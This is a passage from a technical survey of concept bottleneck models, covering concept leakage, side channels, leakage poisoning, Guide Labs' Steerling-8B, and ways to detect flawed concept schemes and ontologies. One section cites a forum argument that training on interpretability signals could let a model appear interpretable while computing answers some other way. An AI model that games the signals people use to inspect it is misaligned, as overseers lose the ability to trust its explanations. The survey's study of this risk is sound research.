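- *leakage between concepts*, where the representation of one concept tells more about another than the true concept does: I(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ) > I(*C*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ)

Their example of the second kind is cancer. A tumour's grade describes how aggressive its cells look under a microscope, and its stage describes how far it has spread. High-grade tumours are more often advanced, so even a pathologist's grade helps predict the stage. Leakage begins when the model's score for grade predicts the stage better than the pathologist's grade would.

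Researchers found that leakage about the task is more common than leakage between concepts and is the main reason models are hard to interpret. Leakage between concepts can help correct errors, because a network that misreads one concept may recover the information from its score for another.

A small demonstration compared networks trained on a yes-or-no task with two yes-or-no concepts. One network learned the concepts separately from the task and rounded each concept score to 0 or 1 before using it, which rules out leakage. The others learned the concepts and the task together and used unrounded scores. With a moderate weight on the concept loss, the scores for the first concept formed separate clusters that depended on the second concept and on the answer, although the network predicted the first concept about as accurately as the one with rounded scores. With a weight a hundred times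 smaller, the distribution of the scores looked more like the answer's than the concept's. Checking concept accuracy can therefore miss leakage.

Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to four causes:

- The concepts are incomplete, so extra information improves the answer.
- The representation of each concept has room to spare, for instance because it is a long list of numbers where a single yes or no would do.
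- The concept loss has too little weight, so training puts up with distorted scores if they improve the answer.
- The last part of the network is too simple for the task. Suppose a disease is present when exactly one of two findings is. A network that only adds up weighted scores cannot express this rule, so training favours scores that already contain the answer.

In the last case, the two findings are a complete set of concepts, but they still leak. So leakage alone doesn't prove that a concept is missing, which matters to anyone using it as a warning sign.

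### Twenty-two concepts for 200 birds

The 112 bird attributes fall into 28 groups, such as size and wing colour. Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 experiment kept only seven of these groups, chosen at random, which left 22 concepts for distinguishing 200 species. Like Koh and colleagues' independent version, a strict model learned to name species from the true concept values. A second model had the same 22 concept units plus a side channel of 500 units that could carry any information from the photograph.

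| Model | Species named correctly | Average AUC of the concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| strict | 47.6% | 0.939 |
| with side channel | 73.3% | 0.937 |

The two models would have looked almost identical if judged only by how well their scores separated photographs with a concept from those without it.

Missing concepts explain only part of the strict model's errors. In the 2025 study, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained a classifier without photographs, using only the true values of the concepts that remained after a similar cut. It named 87.6 percent of the birds correctly. These true values are species-wide labels, so they can include features that a particular photograph does not show, and no model could be expected to read all of them from the image. Still, a strict model that read 22 concepts perfectly would do much better than 47.6 percent. Misreading a concept such as wing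 colour does more harm with 22 concepts than with 112, when dozens of others still point to the right species. The side channel helps by carrying information that the concepts omit and by compensating for concepts that the model misreads.

### Benign leakage

A side channel this large can make interventions useless. If the 500 units carry enough information to identify the bird, the last part of the network can do so without using the 22 concepts, and correcting one of them changes nothing. This happened with the usual joint training, where setting more concepts by hand did not raise the model's accuracy.

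Espinosa Zarlenga argues that designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, and calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The conditions assume that the representation of each concept divides into a part that an intervention changes, *C̄*ᵢ, and a remainder, *R*ᵢ. *R* stands for all the remainders together, and −*i* for all concepts except *i*.

- *Sufficiency*: the remainders carry everything about the answer that the concepts lack, so I(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ I(*Y*; *X* | *C*).
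- *Localisation*: whatever a concept adds to the other concepts' information about the answer is in the part that an intervention changes, so I(*Y*; *C̄*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ, *Ĉ*₋ᵢ) ≈ I(*Y*; *C*ᵢ | *C*₋ᵢ).

For the lizards and newts, the remainder should carry information about scales, and the information about legs should be stored where somebody can correct it. Both conditions concern the representation, but whether an intervention works also depends on whether the last part of the network uses that representation.

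To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = the average of L_Y(*f*(*g*(*x* | *C* := *c*)), *y*)

In this formula, *g*(*x* | *C* := *c*) is the network's representation of the input after an intervention sets every concept to its true value. Any part of the representation that the intervention does not overwrite still comes from the photograph. The term therefore penalises mistakes the model makes even when all its concept values are correct.

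A short derivation shows why this produces sufficiency. With every concept set, *f* receives *C* and *R*. The lowest average loss it can reach is the uncertainty that these leave about the answer:

H(*Y* | *C*, *R*) = H(*Y* | *C*) − I(*Y*; *R* | *C*)

Training cannot change H(*Y* | *C*), which depends only on the data, so the loss can fall only if I(*Y*; *R* | *C*) rises. That term cannot exceed I(*Y*; *X* | *C*), because *R* comes from the input. The proof assumes that *f* is flexible enough to learn the right probabilities and that an intervention does not change *R*.

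There is no similar proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga explains it by saying that training tends to find simple solutions, and that reading a concept from the place where interventions supply it is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere. The paper supports this with a network trained without any concept loss. For the L_int term, the experiment overwrote 22 of the network's units with the true concept values. These units came to predict their concepts on their own, with an average AUC of 0.81, although no part of the loss directly rewarded this.

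With the extra term, the model with 500 side-channel units did respond to interventions. After several interventions, it was more accurate than the strict model with all 22 concepts set. The same pattern appeared in four further tests. One of these had 717 kinds of scene and only about 20 photographs of each, few enough for a side channel to memorise, so three quarters of the side-channel units were also switched off at random during training.

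### Do side channels hide the model's reasons?

Parisini and colleagues reject this kind of flexibility. They hold that a leaking model gives an illusion of interpretability, because its scores do not measure what their familiar names describe. A doctor who sees a high score for tumour grade will assume that the cells look aggressive, but the model may be responding partly to signs that the cancer has spread. Doctors assess grade and stage separately because they need both to plan treatment.

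Parisini and colleagues are especially critical of concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced in 2022. For each concept, these models compute two lists of numbers from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent". An intervention selects one of the lists, but either can carry any amount of other information. Parisini and colleagues found heavy leakage in this design at every setting they tried, and they do not accept a good response to interventions as evidence that such a model is interpretable.

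Espinosa Zarlenga answers that critics rarely define interpretability in a testable way, and offers a test based on the networks' weights. For each species, the last step in both bird models computes a weighted sum of the units. The test compares the five units with the largest weights. On average, the strict model and the side-channel model shared 4.31 of these five units. Two strict models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45, while a side-channel model without the extra loss term shared only 2.01 with the strict model.

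The extra term made the model give the 22 concepts much the same importance as the strict model did, but this doesn't show that the concepts decided the answers. The side-channel model's accuracy was about 26 percentage points higher, so on at least a quarter of the photographs it was right where the strict model was wrong. Most of that gain presumably came from the 500 other units, which can together determine the choice between two similar gulls even if each has a small weight.

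Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a partial explanation is better than none, and that experts, too, often explain their judgements only in part. According to this argument, a strict model with incomplete concepts can also give only a partial explanation, and it is much less accurate. That is true when explaining why a bird belongs to its species. But a strict model whose scores do not leak has an advantage in explaining why the model gave its answer, since anyone can recompute the answer from the scores.

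The better choice depends on how people use the explanation. A birdwatcher who wants the right name should prefer a model with the side channel. A hospital that lets a model act only on findings a doctor has confirmed should prefer a model without one, because the doctor cannot confirm what the other 500 units contribute.

### Leakage poisoning

Interventions should matter most when the input is unusual. For instance, if an x-ray is grainy but still readable, a radiologist can supply the findings that the model misses. In 2025 Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that side channels can fail in this situation.

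The researchers trained the models on clean bird photographs with a quarter of the concepts. They then tested them on photographs with scattered pixels turned black or white, and set the concepts by hand to their true values. The table gives the percentage of birds that each design identified correctly. MixCEM is the design they propose as a remedy.

| Design | Clean photographs, all concepts set | Noisy photographs, no concepts set | Noisy photographs, all concepts set |
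|---|---|---|---|
| plain bottleneck | 79.6 | 5.4 | 79.6 |
| side channel | 87.5 | 4.8 | 24.3 |
| concept embedding model | 92.1 | 6.8 | 44.6 |
| MixCEM | 96.6 | 11.6 | 90.4 |

Noise ruined every design's answers when no one corrected the concepts. In the plain bottleneck, a person who sets all the concepts replaces every number the last part of the network receives, so the noise no longer matters. In the next two designs, some of those numbers still come from the noisy photograph. They are unlike any the last part received in training, so they spoil its answer even when every concept is correct. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

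One proposed minimum standard for interventions is that, after someone sets some concepts, a model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that knows only those concepts. The side-channel model falls far short of this standard. The classifier that doesn't use photographs was right 87.6 percent of the time, and noise in the photographs doesn't affect it. A person who knew all the concepts would therefore get better results from that classifier than from entering the concepts into a model that also uses the photograph.

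MixCEM uses the side channel less when an input seems unfamiliar. For each concept it learns two fixed lists of numbers, for "present" and "absent", which are the same for every image. To each it adds a correction computed from the particular image:

**c**ᵢ = **c̄**ᵢ + (1 − H(*p̂*ᵢ)) · **r**ᵢ(*x*)

Here **c̄**ᵢ is the fixed list, **r**ᵢ(*x*) the correction, and *p̂*ᵢ the probability the model gives to concept *i*. H(*p̂*ᵢ) is the uncertainty of that probability in bits. The model keeps about 92 percent of the correction when it is 99 percent sure of a concept, about 53 percent when it is 90 percent sure, and none when it is 50 percent sure. The method relies on the researchers' observation that models were less sure of their concepts when photographs were noisy.

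Training also prepares MixCEM to work without the corrections. It removes some of them at random, and another loss term penalises wrong answers the model gives when it uses only the true concepts and the fixed lists.

On clean photographs without interventions, MixCEM named 74.5 percent of the birds correctly, against 74.4 percent for the concept embedding model, though its concept scores were slightly worse (AUC 0.872 against 0.894). In the animal task with a tenth of the concepts, it reached 83.7 percent on noisy images with all concepts set, compared with 35.5 percent for the concept embedding model. It did not always meet the minimum standard. In a test with ten object classes and machine-generated concept labels, it reached 88.9 percent on noisy images, while the classifier without images reached 91.3 percent.

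This remedy can fail because a network can be confident about an unfamiliar input. If the model is confident in its concepts for the wrong reason, it keeps the misleading correction. One test of this general kind used photographs in which each species' usual background had changed since training. MixCEM performed better than the models it was compared with when the set of concepts was reduced, but a design that used only fixed lists outperformed it with the full set and no interventions.

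The 22-concept experiment of 2026 used clean photographs, so its 73.3 percent result doesn't show how that model would respond to a person's corrections when an image is noisy. Its extra loss term, L_int, resembles the one in MixCEM, but L_int leaves the side channel on, while MixCEM's term trains the network to answer without it.

### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

A list of 112 attributes can describe every bird species in a data set, but probably no list of concepts contains everything that determines the next word of a text. Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights that the company Guide Labs released in 2026, uses named concepts and allows for what they omit. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the company built it.

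At each position in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, its internal state *h*. A final layer then uses *h* to score every token, a word or piece of a word, that might go there. Steerling has a concept module just before the final layer, which splits the state into three parts:

*h* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*

- *k̂* is the contribution of 33,732 supervised concepts, for which the training text carried labels. Each concept has its own list of numbers, and the model multiplies it by a score between 0 and 1.
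- *û* is the contribution of concepts that the model learned without labels. There are three times as many of these, and PyPI, a public library of Python software, gives the number as 101,196.
- *ε* is the remainder, *h* − *k̂* − *û*.

The list of supervised concepts was machine-generated. A language model tagged a sample of documents, software merged the tags into concepts, and a second language model, trained on these, labelled more than a trillion tokens of text. To check the names, Guide Labs showed raters the words most typical of each concept and asked them to rate how well various names fitted, from 1 to 5. For 34 concepts, the machine-written names averaged 3.98 and names written by other people averaged 3.50. This is good evidence that the names suit the words, though the test covered only a tiny sample of the concepts.

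*ε* is defined as whatever part of *h* the concepts fail to capture, so the three parts add up to *h* however well the concepts work. The module is a bottleneck only to the extent that training keeps *ε* small. Guide Labs kept *ε* small by randomly switching off parts of it during training, so the model could not depend on it, and by adding a loss term that pushed the learned concepts to reproduce whatever the supervised ones left out.

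### What each part contributes

Steerling's final layer is linear, so each token's score is the sum of one term from each part. Guide Labs takes the absolute value of each term and reports the concepts' share of the total. In the finished model, that share averages 87.6 percent, and the remainder's is 12.4 percent. Before the last stage of training, the concepts' share was 85.1 percent. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B*, gives it as over 84 percent.

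The figure combines named and learned concepts, so it could be high even if the model relied mainly on the learned ones and little on the 33,732 named ones. It also ignores whether a contribution is positive or negative, which can mislead. Suppose the named concepts add 10 to a token's score, the learned ones subtract 10, and the remainder adds 2. By this measure the concepts contribute 20 parts out of 22, or 91 percent, but they cancel out, and the final score of 2 comes entirely from the remainder.

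According to the announcement, deleting the remainder, *ε*, from the trained model only slightly changed its scores on several standard benchmarks. But when Guide Labs trained a smaller model, with a billion weights, without a remainder from the start, that model was so much less capable that the company decided to keep *ε*. The results may be compatible, since a network may need the remainder while it learns but hardly use it afterwards. The benchmarks may also not test whatever *ε* carries.

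In other trials with the smaller model, raising the number of learned concepts from three times the number of supervised ones to five times brought no measurable gain. Storing the learned concepts in a compressed form, about 15 times smaller for Steerling, did not reduce ability, but it lowered the concepts' share of the prediction from about 90 to about 80 percent. That share therefore depends partly on how much memory the designers choose to use.

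Steerling's named concepts are therefore far from complete for predicting text. The model has three times as many concepts without human labels as with them, and it still has a remainder that its designers wanted to keep.

### Do the named concepts drive the output?

In *simulus shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong, simulus objected that training a model to match concept labels could make it "appear interpretable without the attributed concepts actually having causal effect" on its decisions. Simulus calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to produce the right signals while computing its answer some other way.

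The simplest form of the objection does not apply to Steerling because, unlike a network that predicts concepts as a separate output, Steerling computes every token's score from a sum that includes the supervised concepts. If someone changes *k̂* and leaves the other two parts of the sum alone, they can calculate in advance how much the scores will change.

A more serious version of the problem is that a concept can carry information its name doesn't describe. Guide Labs itself gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also contains information about gender. The concept's calculated effect would be right, but its name would be misleading. To limit such leakage, the company used the method of Koh and colleagues' independent models for a share of the training steps, replacing the model's own concept scores with the labels. That share started at 100 percent, fell to 50 percent during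 the main training run and reached zero by the end of the last stage. By then the method did nothing to stop the scores from taking on extra meaning. The finished model detects its supervised concepts in new text with an AUC of 0.962, but as the bird example showed, accurate concept scores are little guide to what else affects the answer.

Steering experiments provide more direct evidence. To steer the model, researchers add a concept's list of numbers to its internal state while it writes. Guide Labs tried this with 72 randomly chosen concepts, and another language model rated how strongly each concept appeared in the text and how well the text read, both from 0 to 2:

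| Method, after the main training run | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| naming and describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |

The concepts can affect what the model writes, although asking for the concept in words gave better text. Steering also failed for many rarer concepts, and roughly a third of these never became active, however strongly the researchers added them.

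After the last stage of training, steering scored 1.25 for concept and 1.06 for quality. These scores are weaker evidence about causes, because that stage included exercises that rewarded the model for activating an added concept and for using words typical of it. The earlier result came before any such training.

The earlier result shows that adding a concept changes the text, but not that a concept listed as a reason for an ordinary answer was needed for that answer. Researchers could test this by removing the concept from the sum and checking whether the answer changes. It might not change if the learned concepts or the remainder carry the same information. Guide Labs' measure of overlap between the supervised and learned concepts rose sharply in the final third of the main training run, and the last stage reduced it by 19 percent. This measure detects only linear relationships.

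## How can a mismatch be detected?

Guide Labs expected its list of concepts to be incomplete, so it also gave Steerling learned concepts and a remainder. The designers of a smaller model may believe their list is complete. High accuracy does not prove them right, because leakage can also produce it, so they need more direct tests.

### Same concepts, different answers

The simplest test, which needs no model, is to group the recorded cases by their concept values and look for cases with identical values but different answers. Suppose ten photographs of skin lesions have the same value for every concept, but seven of the lesions are malignant and three are benign. A rule that uses only the concepts must give all ten the same answer, so it can get at most seven right, by calling them all malignant.

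Adding up the best result for each profile gives a ceiling for the whole data set:

ceiling = (1/*N*) · Σₚ maxᵧ *n*(*p*, *y*)

Here *N* is the number of cases and *n*(*p*, *y*) is the number with profile *p* and answer *y*. If the data set contains 90 other cases, none with conflicting answers, the ceiling is (90 + 7)/100, or 97 percent.

Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2026), in *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied this test to Derm7pt, a public collection of 1,011 images of skin lesions. Its concepts are the seven criteria of a checklist for recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They include streaks and a blue-whitish veil. The images have 305 different profiles, and 50 of these (16.4 percent) include both melanomas and other lesions. A rule can get at most 226 of the 306 images with these 50 profiles right. Adding the 705 images with other profiles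 gives a maximum of 931 correct out of 1,011, or 92.1 percent.

The ceiling holds for any model that receives each criterion as a definite value. A model that scores above it on the full collection must be using other information, so the ceiling can also be used to detect leakage. The ceiling may be higher or lower on part of the collection, such as a test set.

The ceiling is 92.1 percent, but the conflicts affect the most important cases. Of the 252 melanomas, 136 (54 percent) share a profile with a lesion that is not a melanoma.

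The test probably also misses some conflicts, because a profile with only one image cannot show any. Suppose lesions with a certain profile are malignant 70 percent of the time. Two images with that profile would have different answers 42 percent of the time, and ten images would include at least two different answers 97 percent of the time. In Derm7pt, the conflicting profiles average about six images each and the others fewer than three. A larger collection would probably reveal more conflicts and lower the ceiling.

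Irrelevant concepts can hide conflicts in the same way. If the designers added the exact time of each photograph as a concept, every image would have its own profile and the ceiling would rise to 100 percent, even though the times add no knowledge about melanoma.

A conflict also does not show whether the cause is a missing concept or a faulty annotation. Nápoles and colleagues describe two images whose records list only one criterion, hairpin-shaped blood vessels. One shows a melanoma and the other a seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. When the researchers examined the melanoma image, they saw irregular pigmentation and vessels of a different shape, neither of which was in the record. If dermatologists confirm this, the seven criteria are enough to tell these two lesions apart, and the annotation is at fault.

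The researchers removed all 306 images involved in the conflicts. The best of the 19 networks they then trained reached 90 percent accuracy on the remaining test images. That figure is weak evidence of how the network would perform on ordinary patients, because the removed images were the cases on which the concepts fail, including more than half of the melanomas. If a missing concept caused some of the conflicts, the removal also discarded the evidence for that concept. Nápoles and colleagues acknowledge that re-annotation or additional concepts could resolve the conflicts, but both are expensive.

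An ordinary network uses the whole image, so comparing it with a concept-based predictor can help to find what the concept list lacks. *AnyBottle* (2026) makes this comparison and adds concepts in rounds to cover what the predictor misses. On six image data sets, the early rounds closed large gaps that affected whole classes, and later rounds improved accuracy less. But the ordinary network may perform better partly because it uses an accidental feature of the data, such as the ruler that a clinic places beside suspicious lesions. In that case, the difference in performance does not mean that the scheme lacks a medical concept.

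### Extra information in the scores

Leakage can also be a sign of a missing concept. Parisini and colleagues turned their definition of leakage into a measurement. For each concept *i*, they express the extra information about the answer as a share of the total uncertainty about it:

leakage about the task = max(0, [I(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) − I(*C*ᵢ; *Y*)] / H(*Y*))

Suppose we want to know whether a cancer has spread, and the uncertainty about the answer is one bit. If a pathologist's grade for the tumour reduces that uncertainty by 0.20 bits and the model's score for the grade reduces it by 0.35 bits, the leakage is 0.15. A similar formula measures leakage between concepts.

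Leakage scores can reveal differences between networks that accuracy does not. In one comparison, two networks identified the concepts and the answers in simple computer-generated images almost perfectly. The researchers then set every concept to its true value. One network did as well as a classifier trained directly on the true values, but the other was 67 percentage points less accurate because it had relied on information hidden in its concept scores. The leakage scores distinguished the two networks without the need to set any concepts to their true values.

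Parisini and colleagues tested how missing concepts affect leakage by removing about a third of the concepts from three artificial data sets and training networks with three different weights on the concept loss. Leakage rose in eight of the nine combinations of data set and weight. But it also rose in seven of the nine when they kept all the concepts and made the task too complicated for the last part of the network.

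They suggest telling these causes apart by training increasingly flexible classifiers on the true concept values. In the example of the disease that is present when exactly one of two findings is, suppose all four combinations of findings are equally common. A classifier that only adds up weighted findings is then right at most 75 percent of the time, while a more flexible one can reach 100 percent. If a concept is missing, extra flexibility does not help. The most flexible classifier is a table that lists the most common answer for every profile, and its accuracy on the data is the ceiling from the contradiction test.

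A leakage score cannot be used to detect a mismatch in a strict model that rounds its concept scores, because such a model cannot leak. In one of the artificial data sets, removing a concept lowered such a model's accuracy from 99.0 to 78.7 percent. Anyone monitoring a strict model therefore has to watch its accuracy instead.

### Swapping parts between models

In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) test whether concept scores mean the same thing in different models. They train several models independently on the same list of concepts, then connect the concept detector of one model (the part that turns an image into concept scores) to the answer head of another (the part that turns scores into an answer). If "black wings" means black wings in both models, the combination should work about as well as the originals.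 If each model encodes something different in its scores, the combination will get more answers wrong.

They tried this on the bird photographs with all 112 concepts, and on drawings of coloured shapes with ten concepts and five possible answers. For the shapes, they also varied λ, the weight of the concept loss. All figures are percentages:

| Task | λ | Accuracy with own detector | Accuracy with another model's detector | Concepts detected correctly |
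|---|---|---|---|---|
| birds | 1 | 70.7 | 70.2 | 95.7 |
| shapes | 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| shapes | 0.1 | 100.0 | 26.1 | 56.6 |
| shapes | 0.01 | 99.6 | 20.5 | 51.6 |

With λ at 0.01, the models still answered almost every question correctly, but a swapped detector did no better than guessing, which is right 20 percent of the time. Some swapped pairs did much better than others, apparently because their codes happened to match.

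In this experiment, the mismatch is also visible in the last column. A model that detects yes-or-no concepts correctly 52 percent of the time is practically guessing, and anyone with concept labels for the test images could see that without the swap. The swap is more useful where such labels are scarce, because measuring the drop requires only the correct answers to the task.

The test cannot detect an error that all the models share. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez note that wings might always appear against a blue background in the training data, which would teach a detector to treat blue as evidence of wings. Five detectors trained on those photographs could all learn this, and swapping them would change nothing. A missing concept may also cause no drop if every model does equally well without it. And because every bird of a species gets the same labels, a pale-winged crow would be mislabeled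 for all five detectors.

Disagreement between detectors on a single image can be more informative. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, five detectors put the probability of "grey legs" at 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, although they agreed that the plumage was black. The model misclassified the bird as a shiny cowbird, which is also dark. The detectors might disagree because the legs are hard to see, or because "grey" has no clear boundary. In the second case, the scheme needs a clearer definition of "grey", and better photographs would not help.

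### Scrambling the scheme

If a scheme determines a network's wiring, as in DCell, the network's units often have no true values to check against. But researchers can rewire the network at random and train it again. If the scheme contributes useful knowledge, the randomly wired network should do worse than the original.

*Sparsity is All You Need* (Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues, 2025) compares networks built from biological pathways with randomized versions of the same networks. Pathways are sets of genes that work together in the cell, and in many of these networks each gene connects only to the units for its own pathways. The researchers took published models with public code (15 according to the abstract, 20 according to the text), assigned genes to pathways at random while keeping the wiring equally sparse, and trained each version 20 times. The random version did at least as well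 as the original in every model they tested, and significantly better in three.

The researchers also tried 30 different random assignments for five of the models, and the results showed that they had not just picked a lucky one. In two of those five, networks with a different share of connections performed significantly better, so the sparsity of the biological wiring was not ideal either.

The random networks even picked out many of the same disease genes. In a cancer model called DeepKEGG, 21 of the original network's top 100 features were already known to be related to tumours, compared with 20 for the random version. These rediscoveries appeared without the real pathways, although researchers sometimes cite such results as evidence that a network has learned real biology through its pathways. The gene measurements alone probably contained enough information to single out those genes.

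The control shows only that the scheme did not improve these predictions, not that the pathways are false. Caranzano and colleagues suggest that the databases cover too few genes and describe pathways as fixed, although pathways change with the state of the cell. The data may also be good enough for the network to learn what it needs through almost any wiring.

Biological content does help in some models. The DNA model in *VANDAM* (2026) receives extra biological information and learns to predict properties of stretches of the sequence. Replacing the extra information with random numbers lowered its average AUC on eight tasks by 3.9 points. In another comparison, predicting the real properties during early training gave an average 4.7 points higher than using a shuffled table of the same properties.

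The result can depend on how researchers scramble the scheme. Suppose that in the real scheme a few pathways contain hundreds of genes and most contain ten, but the random version gives every pathway the same number. The real scheme might perform better because a few large units are useful, whatever genes they contain. A stricter control would keep the size of every pathway and shuffle only the genes.

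Work on brain wiring shows how much this matters. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a network wired like a real brain seemed to learn better than a random one, but that the choice of starting weights and the design of the random network could explain the advantage. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), by contrast, a controller with the fly's real wiring outperformed one with shuffled connections, even though the shuffling preserved each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections. In fast turns, the body-angle error was 8.29 with the real wiring and 13.55 with the shuffled wiring.

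*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) used increasingly strict controls, and many patterns that looked convincing under the weaker controls disappeared under the stricter ones.

A scheme that passes a strict control may still contain errors. A scheme with nine in ten links right should beat a random one, but the comparison does not show which links are wrong. Scrambling one branch of the ontology at a time would help locate the errors, because a branch that can be scrambled without hurting performance is either wrong or unnecessary for the task.

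### Corrections that no concept explains

A person's behaviour can also reveal that a machine lacks a concept. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied robots that learn what people want from demonstrations and from pushes on the robot's arm. The robot has a fixed list of concepts, such as the arm's distance from the table, and tries to work out how much the person cares about each. It assumes that the person chooses among the possible pushes with probability

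P(push) ∝ exp(β · value of the push)

The value of a push depends on the concepts and how much the person cares about them. β measures how closely the person's choices follow that value. With a large β the person nearly always chooses the best push, and with β = 0 the choice is random. The robot estimates β together with the person's preferences. If no combination of its concepts makes a push look sensible, the robot estimates a low β and changes its behaviour very little in response.

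Suppose the person can push the arm up, down, left or right, and the robot considers two explanations: the person wants the arm lower, or further to the left. The push that fits an explanation has value 1 and the other three have value 0. A downward push fits the first explanation, which gives it a probability of 87 percent if β is 3 and 25 percent if β is 0. But a push to the right fits neither explanation. Its probability is 4 percent if β is 3 and 25 percent if β is 0, so someone who pushes at random is about six times as likely to make it as someone who cares only about the robot's concepts. Perhaps the person wants to move the arm out of the sun, and the robot has no concept for sunlight.

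It takes repeated corrections to tell whether the robot lacks a concept or the person pushing its arm slipped, because a single clumsy push would give the same result as a deliberate one. Clumsy pushes should go in various directions, but someone who wants the arm out of the sun will keep pushing it away from the window.

The method cannot detect a missing concept when an existing concept happens to fit the person's corrections. If the shade is below the arm, the person will push the arm down, and the robot will confidently infer that the person wants it close to the table. The method can detect the error only if the sun moves or someone closes the blinds, and the person starts correcting the arm differently.

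### Auditing the ontology itself

Curators can look for faults in an ontology before anyone builds a model from it. If they state that two classes share no members, software can report every term that falls under both. A related check compares the type of each term with the type of its parent. A disease, for instance, should not be a subtype of a chemical. Cimino and others used this check in 2003 on a combined collection of many medical vocabularies, as Verspoor, Dvorkin and colleagues (2009) recount in *Ontology quality assurance through analysis of term transformations*. The check flagged more than 17,000 links. Cimino and others examined a small sample of these by hand and found that 59 percent were wrong.

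People still have to decide whether a flagged statement is false, which requires knowing what it means. *Unintended consequences of existential quantifications in biomedical ontologies* examined a sample of links from several ontologies and found recurring patterns that lead to false conclusions. The reviewers often had to guess from context what a relation meant, because different ontologies had their own relations without clear definitions.

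The wording of terms can also provide clues. Verspoor and colleagues searched the Gene Ontology for similar ideas phrased differently, such as "toluene oxidation to catechol" and "oxidation of lead sulfide". Their program replaced any known term or chemical inside a longer term with a placeholder, dropped small words such as "of", and put the remaining words in alphabetical order. It then reported terms that differed after the first step but matched after the other two.

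The program processed 25,539 terms and produced 190 groups to check. One person checked them in about 12 hours and found a real inconsistency in 67. None of the 67 contained a true duplicate (two terms for exactly the same thing), so most of the repairs would have changed only the wording. But regular wording makes missing links easier to find. In an earlier study of term names, Ogren and others noticed that "regulation of cell proliferation" had no link to "cell proliferation". The Gene Ontology's editors later added many links of this type.

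Definitions can be faulty too, for example when they use the term they define. In *Quality control for terms and definitions in ontologies and taxonomies*, Köhler, Munn and colleagues (2006) used software to pick out 6,001 Gene Ontology terms whose definitions seemed circular or hard to understand. A circular definition does not make a concept wrong, but it leaves curators no way to check whether they are using the concept correctly.

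An ontology's past mistakes can help find its present ones. Ceusters calls this approach evolutionary terminology auditing and applied it to the Gene Ontology in 2009. Ceusters and Mullin later used it on SNOMED CT. For each concept, they listed every broader concept that it had ever had and recorded in which of 34 versions the link was present. They looked for two warning signs:

- *A gap.* The link disappears and later returns, which suggests that editors removed it by mistake. The same concept may have lost other links that nobody restored.
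- *A loss by association.* Editors withdraw one broader concept, and other links that depended on it disappear at the same time.

"Bacterial sepsis" shows the second sign. It used to be a subtype of "septicemia", which was a subtype of "infection of bloodstream". Editors withdrew "septicemia" because it duplicated another concept. The withdrawal was probably right, but "bacterial sepsis" then lost its link to "infection of bloodstream" and to six other broader concepts. A search for patients with bloodstream infections would no longer have found those with bacterial sepsis.

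Ceusters and Mullin checked 100 randomly chosen concepts with each sign. They judged that 83 of those with a gap and 91 of those with a loss by association were missing at least one broader concept. "Acne", for example, was no longer under "disorder of skin". They did not check a comparable sample without warning signs, so they could not estimate how many faults the method misses or how common such faults are in the rest of SNOMED CT. The method also cannot find a link that was wrong from the start and has not changed, as was the case for years with the conoid's link to "microtubule".

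### When the answers share the fault

Every test of a model compares the concepts built into it with something else, usually the recorded answers. If people used the same faulty concepts to decide those answers, the comparison may not reveal the mismatch.

Suppose a clinic uses one concept, "diabetes", for both diabetes mellitus and diabetes insipidus. Its doctors record whether a patient is very thirsty and urinates heavily, and they diagnose "diabetes" whenever both are true. A model that learns from these findings will predict the diagnosis perfectly. Patients with the same findings always get the same diagnosis, so the contradiction test has a ceiling of 100 percent. The model gains nothing from leakage, and detectors trained on the same records should be interchangeable. Scrambling the findings would make the predictions worse, which seems to confirm that the scheme is sound.

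The scheme meets the formal definition of completeness because the two findings fully determine the clinic's diagnosis, but it lacks a distinction that doctors need for treatment.

The clinic could discover the fault by measuring blood sugar, which is high in untreated diabetes mellitus but not in diabetes insipidus. Repeating the contradiction test with blood sugar as the answer will show that patients with identical findings have very different levels. The test works this time because a blood sugar measurement does not depend on the clinic's idea of diabetes.

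Derm7pt contained conflicts only because its diagnoses did not simply follow from the seven criteria. If dermatologists had diagnosed every lesion by adding up points on the checklist, no profile could have contained both melanomas and other lesions. The knee x-rays are closer to that situation, since radiologists use the ten features to assign the severity grade. To find out whether the ten features leave out something important about arthritis, researchers could check which patients later needed a knee replacement. The contradiction test could never find a conflict in the bird photographs, because their labels are complete by construction.

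New populations can expose a fault even if the answers are decided in the same way. Suppose a set of animal photographs comes from a desert with many lizards and no newts. "Four legs" and "long tail" may then be enough to recognise a lizard, and no test on those photographs would show that "scales" is missing. Photographs from a pond would add newts, which also have four legs and a long tail. Similarly, the Gene Ontology's link between the Krebs cycle's enzymes and mitochondria caused no contradiction until curators added bacteria.

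Biologists can also check an ontology against experiments that do not use its terms. *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* (Pitarch, Chagoyen and colleagues, 2025) describes work that compared the ontology with a map of which proteins physically attach to one another. Proteins that take part in the same process should be close together on the map. This was true for most of the Gene Ontology's process terms but not all, and some terms that are not linked in the ontology had proteins that clustered together. Such a mismatch may come from false annotations or gaps in the map, so a curator has to look at the individual proteins before changing a term.

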